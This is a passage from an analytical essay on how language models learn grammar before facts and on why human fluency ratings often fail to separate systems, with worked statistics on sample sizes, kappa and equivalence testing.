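Small models still made logical mistakes. In one prompt, Lily wanted a cat or a dog, her mother refused the dog, and Lily therefore asked for something else. Two models continued the story grammatically, but the one with 2.5 million parameters had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while the one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

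The evidence that models learn coherence later than grammar is weaker than the evidence that they learn facts later than grammar. How much later they learn coherence seems to depend on the kind of text.

### Rules and facts in 100 million words

The usual explanation for why models learn grammar before facts is that grammatical patterns appear more often in the training text. A language has a limited number of common grammatical rules, and ordinary text uses them constantly. There are far more facts about the world, and most of them rarely come up.

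If sentences average 20 words, a corpus of 100 million words contains 5 million sentences. Suppose half of them show a verb agreeing with its subject, and one in a hundred contains a rarer construction, such as "the guest who the clerk greeted". The corpus then has 2.5 million sentences that show agreement and 50,000 that contain the rarer construction.

Suppose also that one sentence in ten states a fact about a particular person, place or thing, which makes 500,000 statements. Suppose these statements draw on a million possible facts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern common in language in which the r-th most common item occurs in proportion to 1/r. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, so the r-th most common fact should appear about 500,000 / (14.4 × r) times, or roughly 35,000 / r.

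| What the model could learn | Expected examples |
|---|---|
| Agreement between subject and verb | 2,500,000 |
| The rarer construction | 50,000 |
| The most common fact | 35,000 |
| The 1,000th most common fact | 35 |
| The 35,000th most common fact | 1 |
| The 500,000th most common fact | 0.07 |

Under these assumptions, even the rarer construction has more examples than the most common fact. About 34,000 facts appear more than once, 98,000 appear exactly once, and 868,000 never appear. Ten times as much text would add many new facts but only repeat the agreement rule another 22.5 million times.

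The counts understate the difference, because what a model learns from one example of a rule applies to others. A model that has seen "the clerk greets" and "the clerks greet" can apply the pattern to a noun it has never seen with that verb. But it can't infer one poet's birthday from another's. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify (the base-2 logarithm of 365), so a million unrelated birthdays take about 8.5 million bits, and no rule can reduce that total.

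Frequency also explains differences within grammar. Zhang and colleagues found that models learned agreement almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Questions and relative clauses, in which a word such as "who" or "what" can be far from the verb it belongs to, took up to 100 million words. They attribute this difference to agreement being much more common and the words that have to agree usually being close together. Even with 30 billion words, the model had not properly learned some subtle contrasts with quantifiers, such as the one between "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which is odd.

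In the Quebec French test, the model did best on syntax, at about 90%, and worst on anglicisms, at about 80%. Many of the anglicism items depend on a decision about a single word. For example, the Quebec language office rejects *matcher* and recommends *correspondre*, although *matcher* is a well-formed French verb. A model can't work out these decisions from a general rule, so this part of "correct French" resembles a list of facts.

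Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn a general rule from examples in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Grokking is when a neural network fits its training examples first and handles new ones only much later. For each BLiMP pair, they picked out the short phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, then checked whether the grammatical or the ungrammatical version appeared word for word in the pre-training text.

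On five grammatical phenomena, a model with 60 million parameters, trained three times on about 200 million tokens each time, reached 80% accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases before it reached 80% on other pairs. The delay was short for regular subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles such as "eaten", whose forms a learner has to pick up largely verb by verb.

Muckatira and colleagues excluded phenomena that the model learned almost at once or never learned well, then kept only those with a statistically significant delay, so these five are not typical of grammar. Familiar phrases also tend to contain common words, which could partly explain why the model learned them earlier. The paper's control, which divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, does not rule this out.

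Still, the study helps explain why rare vocabulary made so little difference to the fully trained models that White and Arase tested. Models may start by relying on particular phrases, but for grammar they can later use general rules instead, whereas no such rule exists for an arbitrary fact.

### Which facts models remember

If frequency is the explanation, a model should learn the facts that its training text repeats and not the others. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained only on English Wikipedia (about 3.6 billion tokens). The researchers had labelled mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other things in this text, including indirect mentions such as "the team" or "he", which a search for names would miss.

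For a question such as which country a city is in, they could therefore count the passages that mention both the city and the country. This count was a better predictor of whether the model answered correctly than any other measure they tried, including views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. Their models correctly answered 66% of the questions about pairs that often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, because most of the test concerns obscure facts.

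Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. This qualifies Rotaru's result, because extra parameters mainly help a model store facts that its training text repeats. The quiz questions presumably concern fairly well-known facts, which would explain why size helped so much there.

The source of the training text also matters. Rotaru compared the largest Neurograf model with RoLlama2, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had adapted to Romanian from the mainly English Llama 2. RoLlama2 scored slightly higher on general quiz questions (69.5% to 67.7%), but Neurograf scored much higher on questions about Romania (69.9% to 53.1%). The models differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with models learning the facts that their training text mentions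 often.

Frequency does not fully explain which facts a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model forgot some very common facts during training and learned some very rare ones. In Rotaru's models, tens of quiz answers, and sometimes more than a hundred, switched between right and wrong from one saved version to the next, while overall accuracy barely moved. Two answers with nearly equal probabilities can easily swap ranks, so a switch need not mean that the model has lost a fact.

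### How a model learns a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how a model learns facts using data in which they controlled every fact. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They generated short biographies from sentence templates and trained a 44-million-parameter model on them. To check whether the model had learned the facts about each person and not just the sentences, they tested it on wordings it had never seen for that person.

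The model learned in three phases:

1. It quickly learned which values are possible and how common each one is, for example that a city follows "is a native of".
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time. It predicted attributes as well as anyone could who knew the overall statistics but nothing about any individual.
3. Finally, it began to connect particular people with their own attributes.

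During the second phase, the model can write a biography but has not learned the facts about the person. It puts a real city where the sentence needs one, but usually the wrong city. This is a clear example of fluency without factuality, although the templates make the language much simpler than real text.

The length of the second phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues found that during this phase the model was developing the internal connections that let it use the person's name when predicting an attribute. To check this, they trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) of a model that had finished the second phase, and the second phase's delay disappeared.

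When some people appeared more often than others in the training data, the model got through the second phase sooner but then learned the rarer people more slowly. Results were best when training started with a small group of people and added everyone else later.

In the third phase, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also began to hallucinate, making confident but false predictions about people it had never encountered. It was less confident about them than about familiar people, but still more confident than it should have been.

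### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that, however good a model is, it will still make some errors after pre-training about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

The argument starts from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains N statements of facts, and S of those facts appear exactly once. If you take out one statement at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the corpus is S/N. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the one you took out, so the chance that it states a fact missing from the corpus is also about S/N.

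In the invented corpus above, S is about 98,000 and N is 500,000, so the chance is about 20%. Nothing in a model's training text helps it answer a question about such a fact. If it names a date anyway, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, a base model's error rate on facts of this kind is at least S/N. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

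The proof uses the facts that appear once in the training text to estimate how many facts do not appear at all, and the unavoidable errors concern those missing facts. The bound would hold even if a model remembered every fact in its training text, including those it saw only once. Real models also forget things, so their error rates can be much higher.

The result depends on several assumptions:

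- The facts are arbitrary, so that no amount of reasoning would reveal them.
- The questions follow the same distribution as the statements in the training text.
- The model has to rely on memory and cannot look anything up.
- The model is roughly calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things actually occur in the text.

The last assumption excludes a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would never state a falsehood, but it would be a poor model of text in which people usually do give an answer. Pre-training rewards a close match with the text, so it pushes a model towards calibration and away from constant abstention. Later training can change this, so the bound has little bearing on a finished chatbot that declines to answer when unsure or searches the web first.

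The problem does not affect common grammatical rules, because almost none of them appears only once, so S is close to zero and so is the bound. The problem would apply to some extent to the more arbitrary parts of a language, such as the gender of a rare French noun.

### Facts come from pre-training too

Models get both their grammar and their facts from pre-training, as van Miltenburg and Lin say. One could therefore object that if fluency is "largely guaranteed" because models inherit it from pre-training, factuality should be too.

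After a few hundred million words of pre-training, a model has largely learned the common rules of a language like English or French, and further pre-training changes its grammar little. Two models of different sizes, trained on different texts, will then be about equally grammatical, though they can still differ a great deal on facts. Whether every model has enough of an ability therefore depends on whether learning has saturated, not on where the ability comes from.

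Models accumulate facts slowly as they train on more text. Gottesman and colleagues compared their Wikipedia models with OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size trained on more than a thousand times as much distinct text. OLMo-2 answered 13.9% of all the questions in their test correctly, compared with 7.4% for the Wikipedia models. On facts that come up often, the scores were 74% and 66%. Even with the extra text, OLMo-2 missed most of the obscure facts. The comparison isn't exact, because the extra text covers much besides Wikipedia, such as mathematics and computer code.

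This makes premise 1 less important than it first seems. Su and colleagues' argument requires only that systems hardly differ in fluency, however they became fluent. The LSTM system in Liu and colleagues' study became about as fluent as the others without any pre-training, at least on short replies. Pre-training is still the best explanation for fluency across a wide range of subjects, because no collection of dialogues for a single task could provide so many examples.

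It also follows that premise 1 holds only where grammar learning has saturated. The evidence comes mostly from short sentences testing common constructions in English, French and Romanian. It doesn't show that models master rare constructions, or languages with little available text, during pre-training.

### What later training adds

*LIMA* (2023) concludes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human raters judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

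Critics think this underrates later training. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples and tested them on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Performance kept improving with more examples, well beyond the number a model needs to pick up the style of an answer. A general preference rating, like the one in the LIMA study, could easily miss such improvements.

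The dispute is mostly about reasoning and following instructions. There is less to dispute about grammar, because a base model already writes grammatical sentences and ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave this ability mostly intact. When Wasserman and Beauchemin fine-tuned all the parameters of their French model on yes-or-no questions, its accuracy on the grammatical minimal pairs fell by only 0.17 percentage points.

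That evidence comes from one small model and one task. Chang and Bergen, who surveyed more than 250 studies in *Language Model Behavior* (2023), say that models learn syntax fairly robustly early in pre-training, but they also cite work in which fine-tuned models had forgotten some of it. Researchers who work on less widely used languages also do not assume that models will be fluent after later training. For *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a study of later training in Norwegian, the researchers built a separate model to score fluency and averaged its scores over 16 responses from each model they tested.

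Facts are harder to add at this stage and easier to lose. Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about a set of invented people and fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of what it had learned about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. It did learn the new facts with longer fine-tuning. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but did not prevent the initial loss.

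The model's attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so it could apparently still find the right name in the text. Zucchet and colleagues think that the new facts overwrote old ones in the feed-forward layers, which hold most such associations. They reproduced the effect in a tiny network with a single feed-forward layer. Fine-tuning on people the model had already learned about did not have this effect.

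In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in a full-sized model. They worked out which facts the model already knew, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. One explanation is that the unknown examples teach a model to give answers its own knowledge does not support.

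Developers therefore often use later training to teach behaviour rather than facts. For the Neurograf assistants, Rotaru had another language model write 178,502 sets of Romanian instructions and responses on topics taken from web addresses. The aim was to cover subjects that Romanians write about, not to supply verified knowledge.

Later training can still make a system's statements more accurate without storing more facts in the model, by teaching the model to abstain or consult a source. For example, PPTOD's extra dialogue training helped it complete more requests, although the restaurants' details came from a database.

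## When human ratings of fluency stop separating systems

Premise 2 holds that pre-trained systems score alike on fluency. The averages that Su and colleagues published are similar, at 1.99 for PPTOD and 1.97 for SOLOIST on a scale with a maximum of 2. The two systems may be about equally fluent, or one may be more fluent and a ceiling effect may hide the difference. A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd so close to the top of a scale that real differences no longer show.

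### What averages of 1.97 and 1.99 imply

If the graders gave only 1s and 2s for fluency, with 2 the top score, then 1% of PPTOD's ratings and 3% of SOLOIST's were 1s. SOLOIST would have received a 1 three times as often as PPTOD, even though their average scores differ very little.

If each of the five graders gave each of the 50 sessions one fluency score, each system had 250 ratings. PPTOD would then have received two or three 1s and SOLOIST seven or eight, so the comparison would depend on about ten ratings.

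A standard formula gives the number of ratings per system that a study needs to detect a gap of a given size:

n = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

Here d is the gap between the two averages, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two systems' scores. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. For fluency, the variances are 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.03 × 0.97, so n is about 765.

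Su and colleagues did not publish the variances, but the averages set limits on them. The variance is lowest if graders used only 1 and 2, and highest if they used only 0 and 2.

| Quality | Gap between PPTOD and SOLOIST | Ratings needed per system, lowest variance | Ratings needed per system, highest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.02 | 765 | 1,550 |
| Truthfulness | 0.22 | 74 | 269 |
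| Coherency | 0.19 | 81 | 196 |

The number of ratings needed to detect a gap between systems is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The fluency gap is one-eleventh the size of the truthfulness gap, so detecting it would take 121 times as many ratings if the scores varied equally. Fluency scores vary less because they are near the ceiling, but this offsets only part of the increase.

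The formula also assumes independent ratings. Five graders who score the same session mostly agree, so their ratings carry less information than ratings of five different sessions. A common correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of graders per text and r is the correlation between them. Using the published kappa of 0.806 as an estimate of r, the divisor is about 4.2, and 250 ratings are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. Detecting the fluency gap would take roughly 650 sessions instead of 50.

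If the graders scored every reply separately, with about seven replies per session, each system would have about 1,750 ratings. These would be equivalent to about 410 independent ratings, which is still too few. For truthfulness and coherency, the 250 ratings are equivalent to about 70 after the correction, close to the minimum needed to reliably detect gaps of that size.

Small samples are normal in this field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 recent papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. None of the papers used a power analysis, the kind of calculation above, to decide how many ratings to collect. The median study had 170 samples and three annotators. With 170 independent ratings per system, a study could reliably tell a system with flaws in 1% of its texts from another system only if the other had flaws in about 7% or more.

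### Why a high p-value does not show that systems are equal

Su and colleagues compared each system with the human clerk using a sign test and got p-values above 0.4. The test ignores ties, and almost every pair is a tie when ratings are near the top of the scale.

Suppose again that each system received 250 ratings, and that PPTOD received three 1s and the clerk five, all on different sessions. Then 242 pairs tie and eight remain, five of which favour PPTOD. The p-value is 0.73. If seven of the eight had favoured PPTOD, p would still have been 0.07. The difference would have been significant only if all eight pairs had favoured the same system.

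A direct comparison of the two systems would have had the same problem. If SOLOIST received eight ratings of 1 and PPTOD received two, p is 0.11, even though SOLOIST has four times as many flawed ratings. Other counts that fit the published averages give p-values up to 0.34.

A high p-value shows that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be equally compatible with a difference that matters. To show that two systems are equal for practical purposes, researchers need an equivalence test, which works as follows:

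1. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the size below which a difference would be too small to matter.
2. They test whether the data rule out that the first system is better by the margin or more.
3. They test whether the data rule out that the second system is better by the margin or more.
4. They conclude that the systems are equivalent only if the data rule out both.

In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For PPTOD and SOLOIST, 250 independent ratings would give an interval from about −0.001 to 0.041. Correcting for graders who score the same sessions widens it to about −0.02 to 0.06.

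The systems pass as equivalent with a margin of 0.1 but fail with a margin of 0.02. At the smaller margin, even two equally fluent systems would need about 840 independent ratings each to have a good chance of passing. A difference of 0.1 would mean that one system makes a minor error in 10 more of every 100 replies than the other. A hotel-booking service might accept that, but a publisher probably would not.

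So the figures support a weaker version of premise 2. They make it unlikely that the fluency gap was as large as the gaps in truthfulness (0.22) and coherency (0.19), which is nearly all Su and colleagues need to recommend that researchers focus on qualities other than fluency. But the equivalence test only compares scores, and two systems that differ in fluency can have equivalent scores if raters give full marks to everything above a modest standard.

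### Agreement when nearly all ratings are the same

The graders' kappa was higher for fluency than for any other quality. When most ratings are near the top of the scale, a few ratings can change kappa a lot, so the high value may not mean that fluency is easy to judge.

Across the two systems and the human reference, about 2% of the fluency ratings were below the top score, if nobody gave a 0. Two graders who each gave a 1 to a random 2% of texts would agree 96.08% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.806 therefore corresponds to agreement of about 99.2%. If agreement had been 98%, kappa would have been 0.49, and at 96% it would have been slightly below zero.

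The same change affects kappa much less when ratings are more spread out. If graders gave 60% of texts a 2, 20% a 1 and 20% a 0, chance agreement would be 44%. A drop of three percentage points in actual agreement would lower kappa by only about 0.05.

Mei and colleagues' own annotations show a similar effect. On yes-or-no questions about the papers, their annotators matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, they matched only 69% of the time, but the kappa was about the same, at 0.52.

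The high kappa in Su and colleagues' study is encouraging because it means that the graders mostly gave their few 1s to the same texts. It does not show that they noticed every error, since five people who all overlook "a indian restaurant" would also agree perfectly. A low kappa for fluency in another study may reflect only a handful of disagreements in an otherwise uniform set of scores. Readers can tell whether it does only if researchers also publish the raw agreement and the number of times each score occurred.

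### Other studies in which fluency scores are close

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2020) found pre-trained systems close on fluency and further apart on something else before Su and colleagues did. Their paper, *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models*, compared four systems that wrote news stories of up to 1,024 tokens. All four used pre-trained models, fine-tuned on 1,000 articles. BART and GPT-2 wrote the story from start to finish. A third system wrote a summary first and expanded it. Their own system, ProGen, started with the most informative words and filled in the rest in stages.

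Three university students rated 50 texts from each system. They scored fluency and the coherence of the whole passage from 1 to 5, and marked whether each sentence fitted the text before it.

| System | Fluency | Passage coherence | Coherent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.59 | 2.95 | 70% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 4.42 | 3.41 | 75% |
| Summary first | 4.39 | 3.37 | 76% |
| ProGen, four stages | 4.46 | 3.83 | 86% |

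The average fluency scores are within 0.20 of one another, but ProGen leads the next-best system by 10 percentage points in the share of coherent sentences. BART has the highest fluency score, so a researcher who relied on fluency would have picked the system with the lowest coherence scores. Tan and colleagues describe the fluency scores as close but report no equivalence test, and the correlation between raters was only moderate, at 0.52.

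Fluency scores can also be close when they are not near the top of the scale. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT-style model with RETRO, which looks up passages in a large text database as it writes. The two models had the same basic architecture and were pre-trained on the same text. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave RETRO an average of 3.826 for fluency and the GPT model 3.818. Both averages are well below 5, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain why they are so close. The models may write about equally well because they have so much in common. Their scores for relevance to the prompt were also almost the same, at 3.726 and 3.715.

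In news summarisation, systems' factuality scores have been as close together as their fluency scores. For *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), three experts rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5. Four pre-trained models fine-tuned for summarisation (T5, BART and two versions of Pegasus) averaged between 4.79 and 4.93 for fluency, and between 4.85 and 4.94 for consistency (whether the article supports the summary). Scores for coherence (4.00 to 4.18) and relevance (4.23 to 4.27) were lower, but also differed little between these models.

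This is a problem for the recommendation to replace fluency with factuality, because these four systems score close together on both. Fabbri and colleagues note that most of the neural systems in their study stayed close to the wording of the article. A system that copies sentences has little opportunity to make a grammatical mistake or invent a fact.

The largest of these studies found no ceiling in fluency ratings. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 243,337 judgements from 2,186 people. In the first part, 12 chatbots answered 453 questions in Chinese in May 2023. Three on-site annotators gave each answer one to three stars on each of five criteria.

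| Criterion | Lowest average | Highest average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 1.96 | 2.82 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 1.93 | 2.71 | 0.78 |
| Logical coherence | 2.25 | 2.83 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 2.41 | 2.87 | 0.46 |
| Harmlessness | 2.83 | 2.96 | 0.14 |

Only harmlessness was saturated in Su and colleagues' sense. Fluency still separated the chatbots, which ranged from GPT-4 to small Chinese models, though less than accuracy did. The two strongest, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, differed by only 0.02 on fluency and by 0.09 on accuracy. Each had 1,359 ratings, but detecting a fluency gap of 0.02 at their score level would take about 4,700, even if the ratings were independent, because the scores were further from the ceiling and varied more.

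Recent human comparisons of fluency and accuracy are often small. In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) adapted two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to medical text. They trained one version further on medical documents. For the other, they first added medical terms to the vocabulary, so that the model could write a word such as "osteoporosis" whole instead of in four fragments. Raters who had studied biology or a related subject judged 20 pairs of summaries, with three raters for each pair.

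The version with the added terms scored 4.35 for fluency and 4.57 for factual consistency, while the other scored 4.12 and 4.25. The fluency gap of 0.23 was larger than the gaps for coherence (0.17) and relevance (0.15), contrary to what premise 2 predicts. But each version had only 60 ratings. Assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, reliably detecting a gap of 0.23 would take about 190 ratings per version. The study is therefore weak evidence that fluency still varies, and equally weak evidence about the other qualities.

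The next table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average ratings as a percentage of the length of the scale, so that results from different scales can be compared. This difference tends to be larger when a comparison includes more systems.

| Study | Systems | Fluency | Factuality or faithfulness | Coherence or relevance to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 2 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
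| Tan and colleagues | 4 | 5.0% | Not rated | 22.0% |
| Fabbri and colleagues, fine-tuned pre-trained systems | 4 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 0.2% | Not rated by people | 0.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first part | 12 | 23.1% | 38.8% | 29.3% |
| Balde and colleagues | 2 | 5.8% | 8.0% | 4.3% |

Fluency usually separates systems less than factuality does, though the difference is sometimes slight. Premise 2 works best for systems of similar size and design, and it was false for the full range of chatbots available in 2023.

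Researchers are also collecting less of the evidence that could show whether human ratings of fluency separate newer models. By Mei and colleagues' count, 55% of papers on long-form generation at the EMNLP conference included a human evaluation in 2023, but only 41% did in 2025.

### Whether the scale is too coarse

Two results suggest that fluency scores are not close simply because a scale with three or five points is too crude. In LLMEval, the scores of 12 chatbots spanned almost a quarter of a three-point scale. In Tan and colleagues' study, the same students rated fluency and passage coherence on the same five-point scale, and only the coherence scores clearly separated the systems.

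The choice of judge matters as well as the number of points on the scale. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the answers on the three-star scale. Its average fluency scores ranged from 2.85 to 3.00, a spread of 0.15, compared with 0.46 for the human annotators. On accuracy, GPT-4's spread was 0.84, slightly wider than the human spread. The ceiling on fluency was therefore partly due to using GPT-4 as the judge. Newer LLM judges may behave differently, but a study that finds no differences in fluency with an LLM judge should check whether people would find any.

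### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison has no top score where ratings can cluster. It is already common. Mei and colleagues found it in 22% of the papers they examined, the same share as Likert scales.

In LLMEval, pairwise comparison separated some models that star ratings did not. Three chatbots had overall averages between 2.310 and 2.312 stars, but their scores in the comparisons, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, ranged from 0.35 to 0.43. But the comparisons came from different annotators, who judged the answers as a whole, so the differences may have had nothing to do with fluency.

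Volunteers in the 2021 study of dialogue summaries chose specifically on fluency, but their choices still did not clearly separate the two pre-trained systems. Premise 2 predicts this, but it is another null result. A study would need about 190 independent comparisons to reliably detect a 60% preference for one system, and about 780 to detect a 55% preference.

Pairwise comparison also changes what people judge. When neither text contains an error, a rater who must choose will probably go by style, and may prefer the more formal or the livelier text. So a clear winner in such a test may not be more grammatical or easier to read.

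### Marking and counting errors

Raters can also mark each error in the text. In translation research, annotators commonly label each error with a type, such as a mistranslation or a grammatical slip, and a severity. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) applied the same approach to text that two larger and two smaller models generated from structured data. Its annotators were native English speakers who had passed a qualification task.

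Suppose two systems each write 100 replies, and three replies from each contain small mistakes. The first system makes one mistake in each flawed reply, and the second makes four. On Su and colleagues' scale, every flawed reply gets a 1 and every other reply gets a 2, so both systems average 1.97. Error marking would give totals of 3 and 12. It should help more with long texts, where one slip and ten slips may both count as "minor errors".

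Marking errors helps less when they are rare and isolated. If one system makes a single mistake in 1% of its replies and the other in 3%, annotators still need to read nearly 800 replies from each to detect the difference reliably. Marking can still make them look for mistakes such as "2 3-star hotel", which are easy to miss in ordinary reading.

Wang and colleagues' study suggests that counting repeated phrases can reveal differences between systems that fluency ratings miss. The fluency ratings of RETRO and the GPT model were practically equal, but a program found repeated phrases less often in RETRO's output. Averaged over four model sizes, RETRO reduced the share of texts with this repetition by 21%. Only 1.4% to 2.9% of the GPT models' texts contained such repetition, so most raters would seldom have seen it.

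Some researchers have already stopped scoring whole texts for faithfulness. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had annotators check summaries sentence by sentence. In English, six large language models scored between 84% and 89% for faithfulness and between 37% and 55% for completeness, the share of key information included in the summary. These scores leave more room below the maximum than SummEval's averages of 4.85 to 4.94 out of 5, but the models and documents were also different, so the scoring method may not explain the difference. Min and colleagues did not measure fluency.

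### Expert raters

Fabbri and colleagues also had five crowd workers rate each summary the experts rated. The two groups' scores were almost uncorrelated. One summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, as if they were rating it as a whole.

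The experts' agreement coefficient was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which the experts reviewed large disagreements and could see one another's scores, so part of the improvement may come from experts adjusting to their colleagues.

Experts are better than crowd workers at telling a fluency problem from a factual one, but their fluency scores still cluster near the top of the scale. Crowd workers gave one well-written summary an average fluency score of 3.4, while experts gave it 5.0. The lower score left more room on the scale, but the experts found no fault to justify it. Experts gave the four fine-tuned pre-trained systems fluency scores between 4.79 and 4.93, and they gave 4.94 to summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article.

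## Where fluency still varies

Most of the systems with similar fluency scores wrote in English and had not been altered after training. Scores vary more when a model was trained on little text in the language it has to write, or when someone changes how it works for reasons unrelated to prose quality.

### Languages with little text

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine open models turn facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object. An LLM judge scored every text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts and, separately, for fluency. To score fluency, it received the text and a list of the names involved, but not the facts.

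The two largest models averaged 4.97 for faithfulness in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian, but their average fluency score fell from 4.43 to 3.53. Their Upper Sorbian text was factually correct but did not read well, the opposite of the pattern in PPTOD and SOLOIST.

Fluency also separated the better models more than faithfulness did. Averaged over the four languages, the five most faithful models scored between 4.77 and 4.96 for faithfulness and between 3.76 and 4.15 for fluency. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 ranked second of the nine models for faithfulness but was the least fluent of these five.

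The fluency scores are rough, however. On texts that people had also rated, the judge's kappa with the human ratings was 0.553 for fluency and 0.712 for faithfulness (in a version that counts near misses as partial agreement). The judge was half a point too strict on fluency on average, and its strictness varied by language. None of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak. The judge also lowered faithfulness scores for text in the wrong language, which partly explains why the smallest models got only 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian.

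Ratings by native speakers are better evidence. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, had three of the cheaper commercial models write short texts in six Southeast Asian languages. Two native speakers of each language rated 810 texts from 1 to 5. The table gives their ratings of 15-word sentences when the prompt named only a topic, and the share of words in texts of all lengths that did not appear in a dictionary of the language. The last column shows how far an LLM judge's scores differed from the speakers' on average, across all the prompts.

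| Language | Fluency, native speakers | Words not in the dictionary | LLM judge's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 3% | −0.04 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 2% | +0.40 |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 25% | +0.44 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 37% | +0.60 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 41% | +0.58 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 84% | +1.19 |

The Indonesian ratings are already near the top of the scale. In Hitu, most of the output was apparently not Hitu, although the dictionary used to check it has only 1,347 entries and must miss some real words. When the researchers added 300 dictionary entries and three sample texts to the prompt, the ratings rose to 2.87 in Hitu and 3.89 in Acehnese. Part of the problem was therefore missing vocabulary, which a prompt can supply.

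The judge's errors matter because researchers often use LLM judges where they cannot find native speakers. This judge was accurate in Indonesian, where fluency hardly needed measuring, but scored Hitu texts far too high. Its ranking of the Hitu texts also barely correlated with the speakers' ranking (0.15). The judge that Kochelka and colleagues used scored texts too low, so no standard correction will fix such scores.

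The French and Romanian models that learned grammar early in pre-training had plenty of text to learn from, but most languages do not have that much text available. Sinanta and colleagues cite an estimate that Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, contain text in only about 4% of the world's languages.

### Later training on translated text

Two models with the same pre-training can also differ in fluency. Norwegian has about five million speakers but no instruction data written by native speakers. Developers who lack such data usually machine-translate it from English. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* fine-tuned a Norwegian base model on translated answers, then trained a second copy by reinforcement learning on answers that copy had written itself, with Mistral Nemo, a general-purpose model, as the judge.

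Five native speakers compared answers to 100 prompts from the two copies and Mistral Nemo. Counting ties as half, they preferred the reinforcement-learning copy to the translated one in 67.5% of pairs and to Mistral Nemo in 91.8%. The translated copy sometimes produced "translationese", understandable wording with traces of the English original. These traces were infrequent, and the raters found the two copies equally fluent in a third of the pairs.

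Reinforcement learning of this kind makes some of the model's own sentences more probable and others less probable, so the model never has to imitate a translator. The judge does not need to write well either. Eight judges scored between 39% and 84% on an automatic fluency scale, but the models trained with them all scored between 92% and 94%. Even the short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning affected fluency. When its 1,000 examples were translated from English into Norwegian, the final score fell from 94.2% to 91.0%.

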